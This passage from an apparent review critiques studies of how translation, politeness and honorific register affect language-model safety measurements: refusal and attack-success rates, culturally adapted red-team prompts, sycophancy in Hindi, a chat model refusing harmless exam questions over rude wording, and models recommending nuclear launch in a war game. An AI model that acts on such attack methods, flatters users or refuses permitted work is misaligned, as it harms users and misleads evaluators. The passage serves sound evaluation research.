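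Referent honorifics matter most for socially loaded prompts about real people. Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia articles tend to omit them for infamous figures, such as R. E. Dyer, the British officer responsible for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. If a system translates a neutral English question about a politician into Hindi without honorifics, the user may seem to disapprove of the politician. A test of political bias would then compare a neutral question with a slightly hostile one.

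The Korean, Japanese, Hindi and Bengali studies show that translation can shift register, and some show how often this happens. None used the translations to test safety behaviour, so they don't show whether a shift makes a model refuse more or less.

### When the translator refuses or softens a request

Developers train many language models to avoid producing harmful text, and a model used as a translator may apply that training to the prompt it is supposed to translate. It may refuse, or it may translate the request but make it vaguer or milder, which is harder to notice because the result still looks like a translation.

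A translator that declines or softens harmful requests can change a benchmark's results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an English test has 40 severe requests and 60 mild ones, and a model refuses 90% of severe requests and 60% of mild ones in every language. Its refusal rate in English is 72%. If the translator declines 20 of the severe requests and the team drops them, the rate on the remaining 80 is 67.5%. If the translator instead turns those 20 into mild requests, the rate is 66%. In both cases the model looks less cautious in the second language, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Softening may also lower the attack success rate, because milder questions tend to draw less harmful answers. The same model could then look less cautious by its refusal rate but safer by its attack success rate.

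When a translation system refuses to translate a harmful request, its refusal can end up in the dataset as the translation. The tested model then receives an apology instead of the request, and its harmless reply counts as safe.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, built a translation procedure that records failures. They translated material from seven English collections into 11 languages, including Hindi and Bengali but not Korean or Japanese. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to generate three sets of translation instructions, one each emphasising structure, the purpose of the test, and fluency. They tried each set with five candidate translators on 70 items in Thai. They chose GPT-5-mini with the purpose-focused instructions, partly because it was cheaper than GPT-5.1, which performed best. For safety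 prompts, a faithful translation had to keep the harmful intent without softening or intensifying it.

The pilot showed that the choice of translator affects refusals. With the same instructions, GPT-4o produced five invalid outputs out of 70, some of which looked like refusals. GPT-5-mini produced two, and the team detected no refusals among its outputs.

In full production, 978 of 6,820 translations from two collections of conversations and safety prompts failed automatic checks. The failures included missing conversation turns and badly formatted files, so the 14% failure rate is not a refusal rate. GPT-4o then retranslated the failed items from the English originals. The first attempt recovered 392, and only four failures remained after later attempts, three in Bengali and one in Polish.

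Al Sahili and colleagues count those four as missing, so coverage is 6,816 out of 6,820, or 99.94%. If they had discarded all 978 failures, every remaining item would have passed, but about one in seven of the original items would have been missing. If the missing items were mostly the most harmful-looking ones, the translated test would have been milder than the English one.

The automatic checks covered format and completeness, so a well-formatted translation of a softened request could still pass. Further screening found that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English. A language model from a different family rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping the intended meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues treat this as automatic screening, not proof that the translations are faithful. The repairs may also have introduced differences in register, since GPT-4o's default register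 may differ from GPT-5-mini's and the repaired items were not a random sample. Dataset developers could record which model translated each item so that researchers can check for these differences later.

### Which harms survive translation

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked whether some kinds of harm survive translation better than others. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts. Half are deliberate attacks that rely on features such as role-play or disguised instructions, and half describe real-world harms such as fraud or hate speech. The team used NLLB, a dedicated translation model, to translate the prompts into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada. Student reviewers fluent in each language checked the translations against the English and corrected them.

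Three models answered the prompts, and a fourth judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives averages across the three models. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Language | Refusal rate | Attack success rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
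| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

Shukla and colleagues report that attack success rose sharply for the deliberate attacks and more moderately for the contextual harms. They conclude that some harms survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. However, they infer this from the models' responses and did not measure how harmful the translated prompts were. Attacks may succeed more often in Gujarati because they kept their force in translation while the model's safety training worked less well, or because translation changed them in a way that made them harder to recognise. The contextual prompts are also a weak comparison because they mostly drew confused or off-topic replies and seldom led to a clear refusal or a harmful answer.

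Shukla and colleagues also argue that safety weakens as languages become more distant from English. Their figures fit this poorly. Hindi and Gujarati are closely related, yet the attack success rate is 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati. Translation quality and the amount of training text in each language could both contribute to the gap. Much of it also comes from one model, LLaMA-3-8B, which had an attack success rate above 45% in Gujarati. The other two models must have averaged less than about 10.5%. All three received the same Gujarati prompts, so poor translation alone can't explain the difference between them, although it could have made one model fail more than the others.

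The remainder is large in every language, including English, where it is 56.0%, as large as in Gujarati and larger than in Hindi. Shukla and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a breakdown specific to the Indian languages, and attribute it there mainly to evasive replies and to harmful answers that an external filter blocked. In one evasive reply, a model answered a harmful request in Kannada with a few facts about the Kannada language and the state of Karnataka. The model may not have understood the language well, or the translated prompt may have been unclear. Native readers could help separate these explanations by rating the clarity and severity of each translated prompt without seeing the English.

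## Experiments that vary politeness or honorific level

The most direct way to test whether register affects a model's responses is to change only the register of a request, within one language. Three experiments come close, but they mainly measured answer quality, and none used harmful requests.

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one other model per language on prompts written at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the design. *The Honorific Effect* (Sato, 2024) put one physics question to six models in Japanese, changing only the form of address. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of polite and impolite wording in English, Hindi and Spanish.

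### Whether the levels sounded as intended

For the eight-level experiment, two of the researchers, who knew all three languages, wrote four versions of each prompt, from very polite to impolite. Two or three native speakers of each language refined these and added intermediate versions to make eight. Native speakers then ranked the eight by politeness in a questionnaire. If everyone had agreed with the intended order, the average scores would have been 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1.

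| Level | Main verb in the Japanese exam prompts ("answer") | Japanese score | Chinese score | English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | *o-kotae itadakemasen ka* | 7.74 | 7.16 | 6.80 |
| 7 | *o-kotae itadakemasu ka* | 6.92 | 6.57 | 5.97 |
| 6 | *o-kotae kudasai* | 5.92 | 5.52 | 5.80 |
| 5 | *kotaete kudasai* | 5.00 | 4.52 | 5.46 |
| 4 | *kotaete* | 3.97 | 3.70 | 4.14 |
| 3 | *kotaeyo* | 3.10 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
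| 2 | *kotaero* | 2.15 | 1.98 | 2.51 |
| 1 | *kotaero*, with an insult and a threat | 1.18 | 1.07 | 2.00 |

Nearly all the Japanese respondents perceived the intended order. The English scores for levels 5, 6 and 7 lie within about half a rank of each other, so respondents found those levels hard to tell apart. Even the English prompt with an insult and a threat averaged 2.00, which suggests some respondents misread the scale. The Chinese averages add up to 33.5, but complete rankings would add up to 36, so either some answers were incomplete or a printed figure is wrong. Yin and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

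A ranking gives the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Level 5 in Japanese isn't necessarily as polite as level 5 in English, even if both ranked fourth from the top.

Sato chose 14 forms of address, including no address at all, the model's bare name, the name with a common suffix such as *-chan*, *-kun*, *-san* or *-sama*, and the name with a title such as *sensei* (teacher), *hakase* (doctor) or *shishō* (master of an art). The paper explains how people use each form, but does not report asking Japanese speakers to rate them. Such ratings matter less for a familiar suffix like *-san* than for finer distinctions, such as whether *-kun* seems more formal in Chinese characters than in the phonetic script.

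Mehta and colleagues had a language model draft their prompts, and annotators with native or near-native proficiency revised them. The prompts' five categories come from two theories of how speakers protect or attack each other's self-image. "Positive politeness" is friendly, "negative politeness" is deferential and indirect, "positive impoliteness" is blunt or challenging, "negative impoliteness" is condescending, and "bald-on-record" is a plain command.

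The annotators agreed strongly on the categories, with an average kappa of 0.83. However, they appear to be the same people who revised the prompts to fit those categories, and the paper mentions no separate raters. Readers who had never seen the definitions might have agreed less.

### What else changed with the wording

In the summarising task, Yin and colleagues always asked for two or three sentences, but they worded the limit more or less strictly depending on the politeness level. At level 8, the most polite, they told the model in English that it didn't need to write more, and at level 2 they told it never to do so. GPT-4's summaries averaged 68 words at level 8 and 58 at level 2. The paper's explanation is that polite, formal language often accompanies longer text in human writing. A simpler explanation is that "you don't need to" leaves more room for a longer summary than "never"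 does.

The task sometimes changed too. When the models had to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, the two politest English prompts asked how to analyse the sentence, while the others asked for the analysis. Each task also had only one wording per level, so an odd result at one level might come from an accidental feature of that wording.

Each of the five categories in the newer study has 100 prompts per language, so a single odd wording affects the results less. But the categories differ in length and content as well as tone. "Explain quantum entanglement" has three words, while the deferential version has 14. The blunt version adds a remark about the model's ignorance. A difference in results between these prompts could come from their length, an apology, the remark about ignorance or an indirect question.

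In Sato's experiment the request barely changed, but a title such as *hakase* shows respect and also implies that the model is an expert. The baseline did not address the model, so any comparison with it also includes the effect of adding the model's name. Comparing the bare name with the name plus *-san* would isolate the suffix better.

### Honorific grammar and courtesy wording

None of the researchers varied honorific grammar and courtesy wording independently of each other. The Japanese comparison of forms of address comes closest, because every question ended in the polite *setsumei shite kudasai* ("please explain"). Only the address term changed, so the effect of verb endings remains untested. The Hindi prompts were sorted by politeness strategy, and the pronouns *tu*, *tum* and *aap* were not compared separately. If the rude prompts tended to use a familiar pronoun and the deferential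 ones *aap*, pronoun and strategy changed together.

The eight Japanese levels also mostly mix grammar with courtesy wording, but the exam prompts at levels 5 and 6 are almost a matched pair. *Kotaete kudasai* and *o-kotae kudasai* both mean "please answer", but the second uses a respectful form for the listener's action. The prompts otherwise differ in only one verb. Moving from the ordinary to the respectful form changed the score from 51.1% to 50.1% for GPT-3.5, from 73.2% to 72.7% for GPT-4, and from 38.6% to 39.3% for Swallow-70B, a model specialised in Japanese.

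Levels 4 and 5 also share a main verb, but Level 4 drops *kudasai* and the polite ending *desu*, which changed the three scores by −0.6, +0.5 and −1.2 points. The test had 5,591 questions, so chance could account for much of a one-point difference. On this evidence, ordinary changes in Japanese honorifics had little effect on how well these models answered exam questions, although each comparison uses only one pair of wordings.

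### Effects on answer quality

The table shows Yin and colleagues' results on multiple-choice exam questions. They counted an answer as correct if the right option number appeared anywhere in it. The Chinese figures are low partly because of how they scored a subset of the test, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Language | Model | Level 8 | Range over levels 2 to 7 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
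| English | GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 57.1–59.4 | 51.9 |
| English | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 73.9–79.1 | 76.5 |
| English | Llama2-70B | 55.1 | 49.0–55.3 | 28.4 |
| Chinese | GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 22.5–23.4 | 19.6 |
| Chinese | GPT-4 | 29.7 | 29.8–30.6 | 29.9 |
| Chinese | ChatGLM3 | 20.6 | 19.4–21.5 | 20.7 |
| Japanese | GPT-3.5 | 50.0 | 49.7–52.0 | 44.8 |
| Japanese | GPT-4 | 72.0 | 72.3–73.6 | 71.2 |
| Japanese | Swallow-70B | 38.2 | 37.4–39.3 | 33.3 |

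In English, GPT-3.5 did best with the most polite prompt, and Llama's scores mostly fell as the prompts became less polite. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 did worst at the two extremes. The paper suggests that Chinese exam questions are not normally phrased so politely. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at level 2, a blunt command without an insult, and GPT-4 did best at level 4, the casual *kotaete*.

Yin and colleagues conclude that rudeness often harms performance, that extra politeness doesn't always help, and that the best politeness level depends on the language. The evidence that rudeness harms performance comes largely from the prompt with an insult and a threat, which caused the biggest drops. The evidence for a best level is weaker because the team compared every pair of levels, 28 pairs for each model in each language, so some differences would look significant by chance.

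Sato sent each form of address to each model 50 times, for a total of 4,200 responses. Averaged over the six models, responses were 4.9% longer with *hakase* than with no form of address, and 3.7% shorter with *-chan*, a suffix for children and close friends. Every other form changed the length by less than 2.5%. A single model's responses varied in length by about 15% around their average, so even with 50 repeats, a 3% difference between two forms in one model could easily be chance.

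More respectful forms of address did not reliably make the answers more formal. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes became chattier when addressed as *senpai* (a senior colleague or student) or *shishō*, using more exclamation marks and phrases like "let's learn together". Cohere's chatbot Coral mentioned quantum mechanics in 62% of its responses when addressed by the most reverent title, *oshishō-sama*, compared with 42% when the prompt included no form of address.

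ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes confused conservation of momentum with conservation of energy, most often after *-kun* and *sensei*, with ten cases each. The paper reports 50 such errors in 900 responses, but 14 forms of address with 50 repeats each make only 700. Every response answers the same physics question, so the repeats show how much a model's answers vary on that question, but not whether the form of address would matter on another.

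Mehta and colleagues gave each of 1,500 prompts to five models three times, once with no chat history, once after a polite exchange and once after an impolite one. The models were Gemini-Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3. Software scored each of the 22,500 responses from 0 to 1 for coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness, context retention, lack of toxicity, conciseness and readability, and the team averaged the eight scores.

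They then tested how much of the variation in these averages was associated with the prompt's wording and how much with the chat history. The *p* value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the factor had no effect.

| Language | Variation linked to wording | Variation linked to chat history |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7.8% (*p* = 0.21) | 11.1% (*p* = 0.02) |
| Hindi | 5.2% (*p* = 0.49) | 2.8% (*p* = 0.39) |
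| Spanish | 24.5% (*p* < 0.001) | 3.0% (*p* = 0.25) |

With five categories and 75 averages per language, wording would account for about 5.4% of the variation by chance alone. The Hindi figure is no higher than that, and the English figure is only slightly higher. Wording had a reliable effect only in Spanish, where blunt prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly ones and condescending prompts scored 0.045 higher than friendly ones. The abstract's claim that Hindi works best with deferential prompts rests on a pattern that could easily be due to chance.

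The abstract also attributes an improvement of up to 11% to polite prompts. That figure comes from varying the politeness of the chat history. In English, Llama averaged 0.639 after a polite exchange, 10.6% higher than its 0.578 after an impolite one. Across all five models, the advantage of a polite history in English was 0.030 points.

The Hindi analysis may also have missed a real effect. It counted stable differences between the five models as random noise, even though every model saw every category. Comparing each model with itself across categories would have removed a little under half of the noise.

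Some of the automatic measures are doubtful outside English. The readability formula and the grammar test behind the clarity score were developed for English. Gemini's answers to friendly prompts without a chat history scored 0.94 for lack of toxicity in English but 0.54 in Hindi. The topics were harmless, so the gap is more likely due to the toxicity detector than to toxic answers in Hindi.

The printed data also contain errors. Gemini has identical values on all eight measures for two English conditions (condescending prompts without history and friendly prompts after a polite exchange), but the composite scores are 0.674 and 0.635. The eight values average 0.635, which matches only the second score. One wrong cell would hardly change the overall result, but anyone relying on small differences should recompute the scores first.

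### Refusals of harmless tasks

The chat version of Llama2-70B shows the clearest link between rude wording and refusal. Its exam score fell to 28.4% with the insulting English prompt, and in one reply printed in the paper it declined to answer because of the threatening and derogatory language. Yin and colleagues also tested the base model, which lacks the later training on instructions and human preferences, and it scored 54.7% at the most polite level and 51.2% at the rudest. The chat model's much larger drop therefore probably came from that later training, although the team had to adapt the prompts for this comparison.

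This shows that a chat model can refuse a harmless question because of how the user asks it. But the trigger was an insult and a threat, and no translator would add those by choosing *kotaete* over *kotaete kudasai*. The same model scored 51.3% at level 2.

Refusals also complicated the team's test of social bias. The models rated pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", and the bias score was the percentage of pairs that received different ratings. With the rudest English prompt, GPT-3.5 often refused to rate either sentence, which made it look less biased. Llama tended to refuse only one, which counted as bias. In Chinese, GPT-4's score for age bias rose from 10% at level 2 to 31% at level 1. This result is more relevant to safety than an exam score, but the prompt again contained a threat.

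The other two experiments provide even less evidence about safety. Sato measured the length, style, consistency and content of physics explanations. Mehta and colleagues excluded requests for harmful content, so their toxicity score describes responses to ordinary questions.

### A design that would test safety

No published experiment seems to have tested how honorific level affects refusal or sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong) using expert-checked prompts, although a recent one could have gone unnoticed. Quality scores cannot replace such an experiment, because a model could answer exam questions equally well in every register and still be more likely to refuse a risky request in one of them.

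A suitable experiment would start with requests that native speakers write once and then change only in the relevant forms. In Korean, *allyeo jwo*, *allyeo jwoyo* and *allyeo juseyo* leave one combination of speech level and referent honorific untested, so the researchers could put the honorific on someone else. Each prompt could include a harmless background sentence saying that an older neighbour is coming tomorrow, with one of these verbs:

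| Speech level | Without *-si-* | With *-si-* |
|---|---|---|
| hae | *wa* | *osyeo* |
| haeyo | *wayo* | *oseyo* |

The request would keep the same speech level as the background sentence. This tests respect for a third person, so the experiment would still need the three request forms to test respect for the listener. A Hindi experiment could similarly pair each of *batao* and *bataiye* with both the plain and honorific forms for a third person.

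Experiments need to vary polite wording separately from speech level. A Korean speaker can soften *allyeo jwo* ("tell me") by adding *jom* ("a little") or by asking *allyeo jul su isseo?* ("can you tell me?") without leaving the hae level. If softening the request changed the refusal rate and changing the speech level did not, the softer wording would be the cause. Trained native speakers would check that each form sounded natural and conveyed the intended relationship before the prompts were used to test any model.

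Every risky request would also need a harmless counterpart with the same structure. Suppose a model refuses 60% of risky requests in hae and 70% in haeyo. If its refusals of harmless requests also rise, from 2% to 12%, the polite register makes it more reluctant in general. If they stay at 2%, the polite register makes it more cautious only with risky requests. The researchers should record refusals and harmful answers separately, and annotators should not see the register of the prompt.

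A test of sycophancy could use the same forms. In each prompt, the user would state an opinion about a factual question and ask whether it is right. Half the opinions would be true, to distinguish a model that agrees more often with everyone from one that agrees more often only with mistaken users.

Repeated sampling is necessary because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, but extra repeats can't make up for having too few different requests. The standard error of the average effect of register is roughly √((*s*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*)/*m*), where *m* is the number of requests, *k* the number of repeats in each form, *p* the refusal rate and *s* the standard deviation of the effect across requests. The table assumes *p* = 50% and *s* = 15 percentage points.

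| Requests | Repeats in each form | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 1 | 7.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1.2 points |

Sending a thousand requests once each gives a slightly better estimate than sending a hundred requests ten times each, but native speakers would have ten times as many prompts to check. With 500 requests sent ten times each, a team that found no difference could rule out an average effect larger than about 2.4 points. Suppose this limit held in both Korean and Japanese, and 80% of a benchmark's Korean prompts and 30% of its Japanese prompts were polite. Politeness would then add at most 1.2 points to the gap between the languages if its effect were the same in both, and at most about 2.6 points if it raised refusals in one language and lowered them in the other.

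## Experiments that compare safety behaviour across languages

Several recent experiments measure safety behaviour across languages without varying the register within each language. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports on 1,584 simulated group conversations across 16 languages. An instruction meant to keep a group safe worked in English but, by Fukui's measure, made matters worse in Japanese.

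### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

In each simulation, ten copies of a language model, called agents, play characters with fixed ages, jobs and personalities. The characters live in a residential facility under an authority figure and talk for 15 turns. Scripted events escalate from ordinary friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of anyone who resists. None, some or all of the agents receive a safety instruction, about 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep to their ethics under pressure.

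Software then scores the conversation on a "collective pathology index":

index = *z*(private thought) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective content)

Each *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below a reference average, and a higher index is worse. The software detects private thought by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks, and it detects the other two with keyword lists.

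The first experiment compared English and Japanese at five shares of instructed agents, with 15 runs at each share. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. The Japanese rise is much less certain than the English fall (*p* = 0.038), and Fukui had not predicted it. The abstract calls all four of the paper's experiments preregistered, but the methods section describes this one as exploratory.

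The second experiment used 1,174 runs in 16 languages. With the instruction, the index fell in eight languages, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight. Dutch, Italian and French had the largest rises, ahead of Japanese, while the Korean rise was very small. Fukui could not distinguish the combined slope for the eight languages with a rise from zero, so "no clear benefit" describes them better than "backfire". Fukui also reports that the two groups separate completely on the change in the index, but this was inevitable because the groups were defined by the sign of that change.

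Another of the experiments compared three model families. The English improvement appeared in all three, but whether Japanese got worse depended on the model.

### Translated scenes and word lists

For the 16-language experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the characters, events, feedback messages and keyword lists. It adapted names and adjusted politeness to local norms instead of translating it literally. Fukui had the materials back-translated for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and acknowledges that no native speaker reviewed them.

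Fitting politeness to local norms is reasonable, but register then varied by language, and nobody recorded how. In Korean, the translator had to decide whether the residents address each other in haeyo or hae, and which speech level the authority figure uses to give orders. These choices could affect how readily a character objects. Back-translation would not have revealed them, and Dutch, Italian and French, the three languages with the largest rises, were not back-translated because they use the Latin alphabet.

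The same problem affects Fukui's cultural explanation. Fukui correlated each language's results on a second index, described below, with its country's "power distance", a measure of how far people accept unequal power. The correlation was suggestive but not conclusive (*r* = 0.47, *p* = 0.064). A translator that fits politeness to local norms may well write more deferential dialogue for countries with high power distance. The correlation could then reflect the translated dialogue instead of anything the model had learned about the culture.

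The safety instruction stayed in English. (Fukui lists it once among the translated materials, but twice states that agents received it in English whatever the language of the conversation.) Keeping it in English removes one source of translation error and resembles how many companies deploy models, but only the English-speaking agents then had an instruction in the language they were using. English showed the largest improvement of all 16 languages, and this match may have contributed. The match can't explain why the index fell in Spanish and rose in Italian, since agents in both languages received the English instruction.

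Translation also affected the measurement. The English lists had 32 sexual and 31 protective terms, while the lists for other languages had up to 40 and 43. An incomplete list can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose that agents behave identically in two languages, and that in each the instruction adds 100 protective words per run and raises the private thought score by 0.6. If one language's list catches all the added words and the other's catches only half, the protective score rises by 0.88 in the first language and 0.44 in the second, using Fukui's standard deviation of 113.73 matches per run. The index then falls by 0.28 in the first language and rises by 0.16 in the second.

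Fukui compared the software's counts with human labels on 200 utterances and found good agreement (kappa above 0.85). If the utterances were spread evenly over 16 languages, each language would have about 12, too few to detect a weak list for any one language.

In a further analysis, Fukui traced the split between the two groups of languages to private thought, the measure of which does not depend on the word lists. The groups also differed in protective content by 0.83 standard deviations, in the direction that incomplete lists would produce. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only eight languages in each group it is too large to dismiss. The private-thought measure is weakened by differences in how writers of each language use parentheses. In casual Japanese writing, for example, a character in parentheses often stands for laughter.

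Another of Fukui's measures is the ratio of words for the group, such as "everyone", to references to individuals, such as names and "you". Japanese speakers usually leave out "you" when it is clear from context, so a high ratio partly reflects Japanese grammar. Within Japanese, the ratio rose from 27 to 181 when all the agents received the instruction, and that change is still informative.

### What holds within one language

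Comparisons within one language, between runs with and without the instruction, are more reliable. Both sets of runs use the same characters, scenes and word lists, so a translation error cannot by itself produce the difference. The fall in English is therefore still valid, and so is the rise in Japanese for this script.

When all the Japanese agents had the instruction, 93 of their 134 private thoughts came at the single turn that introduced the sexual theme. The result therefore depends heavily on how that scripted event reads in Japanese, and a different Japanese script might give a different result.

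The instruction looks better when judged by refusals than by the index. When the authority figure imposed silence on the group, 52% of the Japanese agents refused without the instruction and 74% refused with it. Fukui argues that these refusals appealed to the group without confronting anyone. Fukui may be right, but a benchmark that counted refusals would have recorded an improvement.

In groups where only some agents had the instruction, Fukui could compare instructed and uninstructed agents within one conversation. When half the group was instructed, the instructed Japanese agents scored 0.28 and the others −0.71. Fukui says the English agents showed the opposite pattern, but the printed English scores are 0.90 for instructed agents and 0.13 for the others. Either a figure is wrong or the instructed agents scored worse in both languages when half the group was instructed.

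The second index, for "dissociation", adds private thought to protective content and subtracts sexual content. It rose with the share of instructed agents in 15 of the 16 languages, and Fukui interprets this rise as a gap between what agents say and what they do. But the instruction tells agents to protect people, so an agent that obeys by speaking up and avoiding sexual content also raises the index. The rise may therefore largely reflect agents following the instruction.

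### Keeping the prompt in English

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed the language without translating the prompt. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a board game, choosing an action from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 translated the English prompt into Japanese, French and Portuguese, and each model answered 30 times per language in each of three scenarios. In the scenario where the model's country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% and 13%, respectively. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

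Touchent points out that Claude produced the translations and that Claude models show the effect most consistently. He is somewhat reassured by the Gemini result, since Gemini did not translate anything. But Gemini received the same Claude translation, so if the Japanese version sounded less aggressive, that could have affected both model families. Gemini also launched in every French run, so switching from English did not always make a model more cautious.

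Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language of reasoning separately, using only Sonnet and the scenario in which its country was winning. An added sentence told the model to write all its analysis in English or in Japanese. These are the launch rates, each from 30 runs:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

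In the first row, the model read the same English scenario both times, so the fall from 93% to 37% cannot be explained by a translator's choice of register, a milder word or an unnatural phrase.

The prompt also affected the results, although Touchent concludes that the reasoning language drives the effect and the prompt language does not. When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it launched in 11 of 30 runs with the English prompt and 2 of 30 with the Japanese one, a difference unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01 on Fisher's exact test). This difference could come from the Japanese language or from Claude's translation.

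The result also depends on the added sentence. Telling Sonnet to reason in English when it already had an English prompt raised launches from 40% to 93%, a change nearly as large as the one from switching the reasoning to Japanese. It is hard to know how the two languages would compare under a different instruction.

It is also unclear how the reasoning language affects the decision. In the answer format that Touchent prints, the action number comes before the written reasoning. A model that fills in the fields in order chooses its action before it writes the Japanese explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the choice. Hidden reasoning before the answer might have caused it, but Touchent notes that this reasoning could be in another language. The instruction to use Japanese might also influence the decision directly.

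The model also writes in a distinct style when it reasons in Japanese. The printed analyses use plain forms, as written Japanese arguments usually do, and often mention moral duty. The model may be imitating a kind of Japanese essay that treats nuclear weapons this way. The experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the kinds of text the model has seen in it, though many practical purposes don't require this.

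In the same scenario of the main experiment, Sonnet used moral vocabulary in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones. Touchent chose the keywords after reading the answers, and Claude translated the lists. The Japanese list includes *gisei*, a common word for a sacrifice or a victim, but the English list has no direct counterpart. Comparing only the English runs avoids this mismatch. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not.

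### One prompt for language, seven for culture

Testing a model on both a direct translation and a culturally adapted version of the same prompt can, in principle, separate the effect of language from that of cultural adaptation. Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, used this design to study sycophancy, with 50 items in English, literal Hindi and culturally adapted Hindi. In each item, a user states a belief or plan and asks a question, and the model chooses between a sound answer and one that goes along with the user.

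Four models chose the agreeable answer more often in adapted Hindi than in English, by 12 to 16 percentage points. Only one of them, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, also answered the literal Hindi version:

| Version | Agreeable answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Literal Hindi | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Adapted Hindi | 8 of 50 | 16% |

Sattigeri attributes 2 points to language and 14 to cultural adaptation, or one item and seven items. The seven-item difference is probably not due to chance. An exact test for matched items gives a *p* value of about 0.02 if the one literal item is among the eight adapted ones, and about 0.04 if it is not. But this test only shows that the two Hindi versions produced different answers.

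Sattigeri says the adaptations mainly made the style more formal and deferential. None of the ten printed examples moves the scenario to a new setting. The English items already ask about topics such as cricket and the number of Indian states, so there was little to adapt. The effect that the study calls cultural could therefore be partly due to register.

Sattigeri did not label honorific forms or test *tu*, *tum* and *aap* separately. In the printed examples, the user never says "you", and both Hindi versions use *aap* where an answer addresses the user. The formality changes through other wording, such as *mera manna hai* ("my belief is") in place of *mujhe lagta hai* ("it seems to me").

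That substitution also makes the user sound more certain. In four of the ten examples, the English user says "I believe", the literal Hindi weakens this to "it seems to me", and the adapted version restores it. The model may have agreed more because the user sounded surer. In another example, the user plans to take antibiotics without a doctor's "prescription" in the literal version but without a doctor's "advice" in the adapted one, which changes the plan slightly. The adaptations are not always more formal, since an item about investing replaces a formal Hindi verb with an everyday one.

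Some items are doubtful in every language. In one, the user correctly says that India has 28 states, but the answer that counts as sycophantic says it has "only 28 states". Another item gives hockey as India's national sport, although India has no official one. The whole effect comes from eight answers, so a few such items could change the result.

The study also reports agreement of 78% to 84% as a check on item quality. Sattigeri defines this as agreement between human annotators, but each figure equals 100% minus a model's sycophancy rate, so it doesn't measure whether the annotators agreed. The highest sycophancy rate, reported as 21.7% for Llama 3, should probably be 20%, since the category counts add up to 10 of 50.

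### Local detail and attack success

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, adapted the scenarios in harmful prompts as well as translating them. They took prompts from English collections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce two versions in each of Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. The first was a direct translation. For the second, the model reduced the English prompt to an outline with slots for elements such as the target and the method, then filled the slots with details from local news, laws and online communities. Each language had 500 pairs.

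Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmful. Attack success was higher with the adapted prompts in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The table gives averages over the four models and the change in two scores that GPT-4.1 assigned to the prompts. The detail score (0 to 5) measures how many of the expected elements a prompt contains, and the cultural depth score (0 to 3) measures how closely the prompt reflects the local setting.

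| Language | Direct translation | Adapted | Rise in attack success | Rise in detail score | Rise in cultural depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 | 0.44 | 1.70 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 | 0.49 | 2.36 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 | 1.37 | 1.47 |

The adapted prompts were more specific in every language, but there is little evidence that the extra detail made them more effective. Thai prompts gained the least detail and had the largest rise in attack success, while Japanese prompts gained the most and had the smallest rise. Korean prompts about misinformation gained more detail than most other Korean categories, yet their attack success fell by 15.5 points. Four languages are too few to settle the question, but cultural depth explains the results no better, since Thai prompts also gained the least cultural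 depth.

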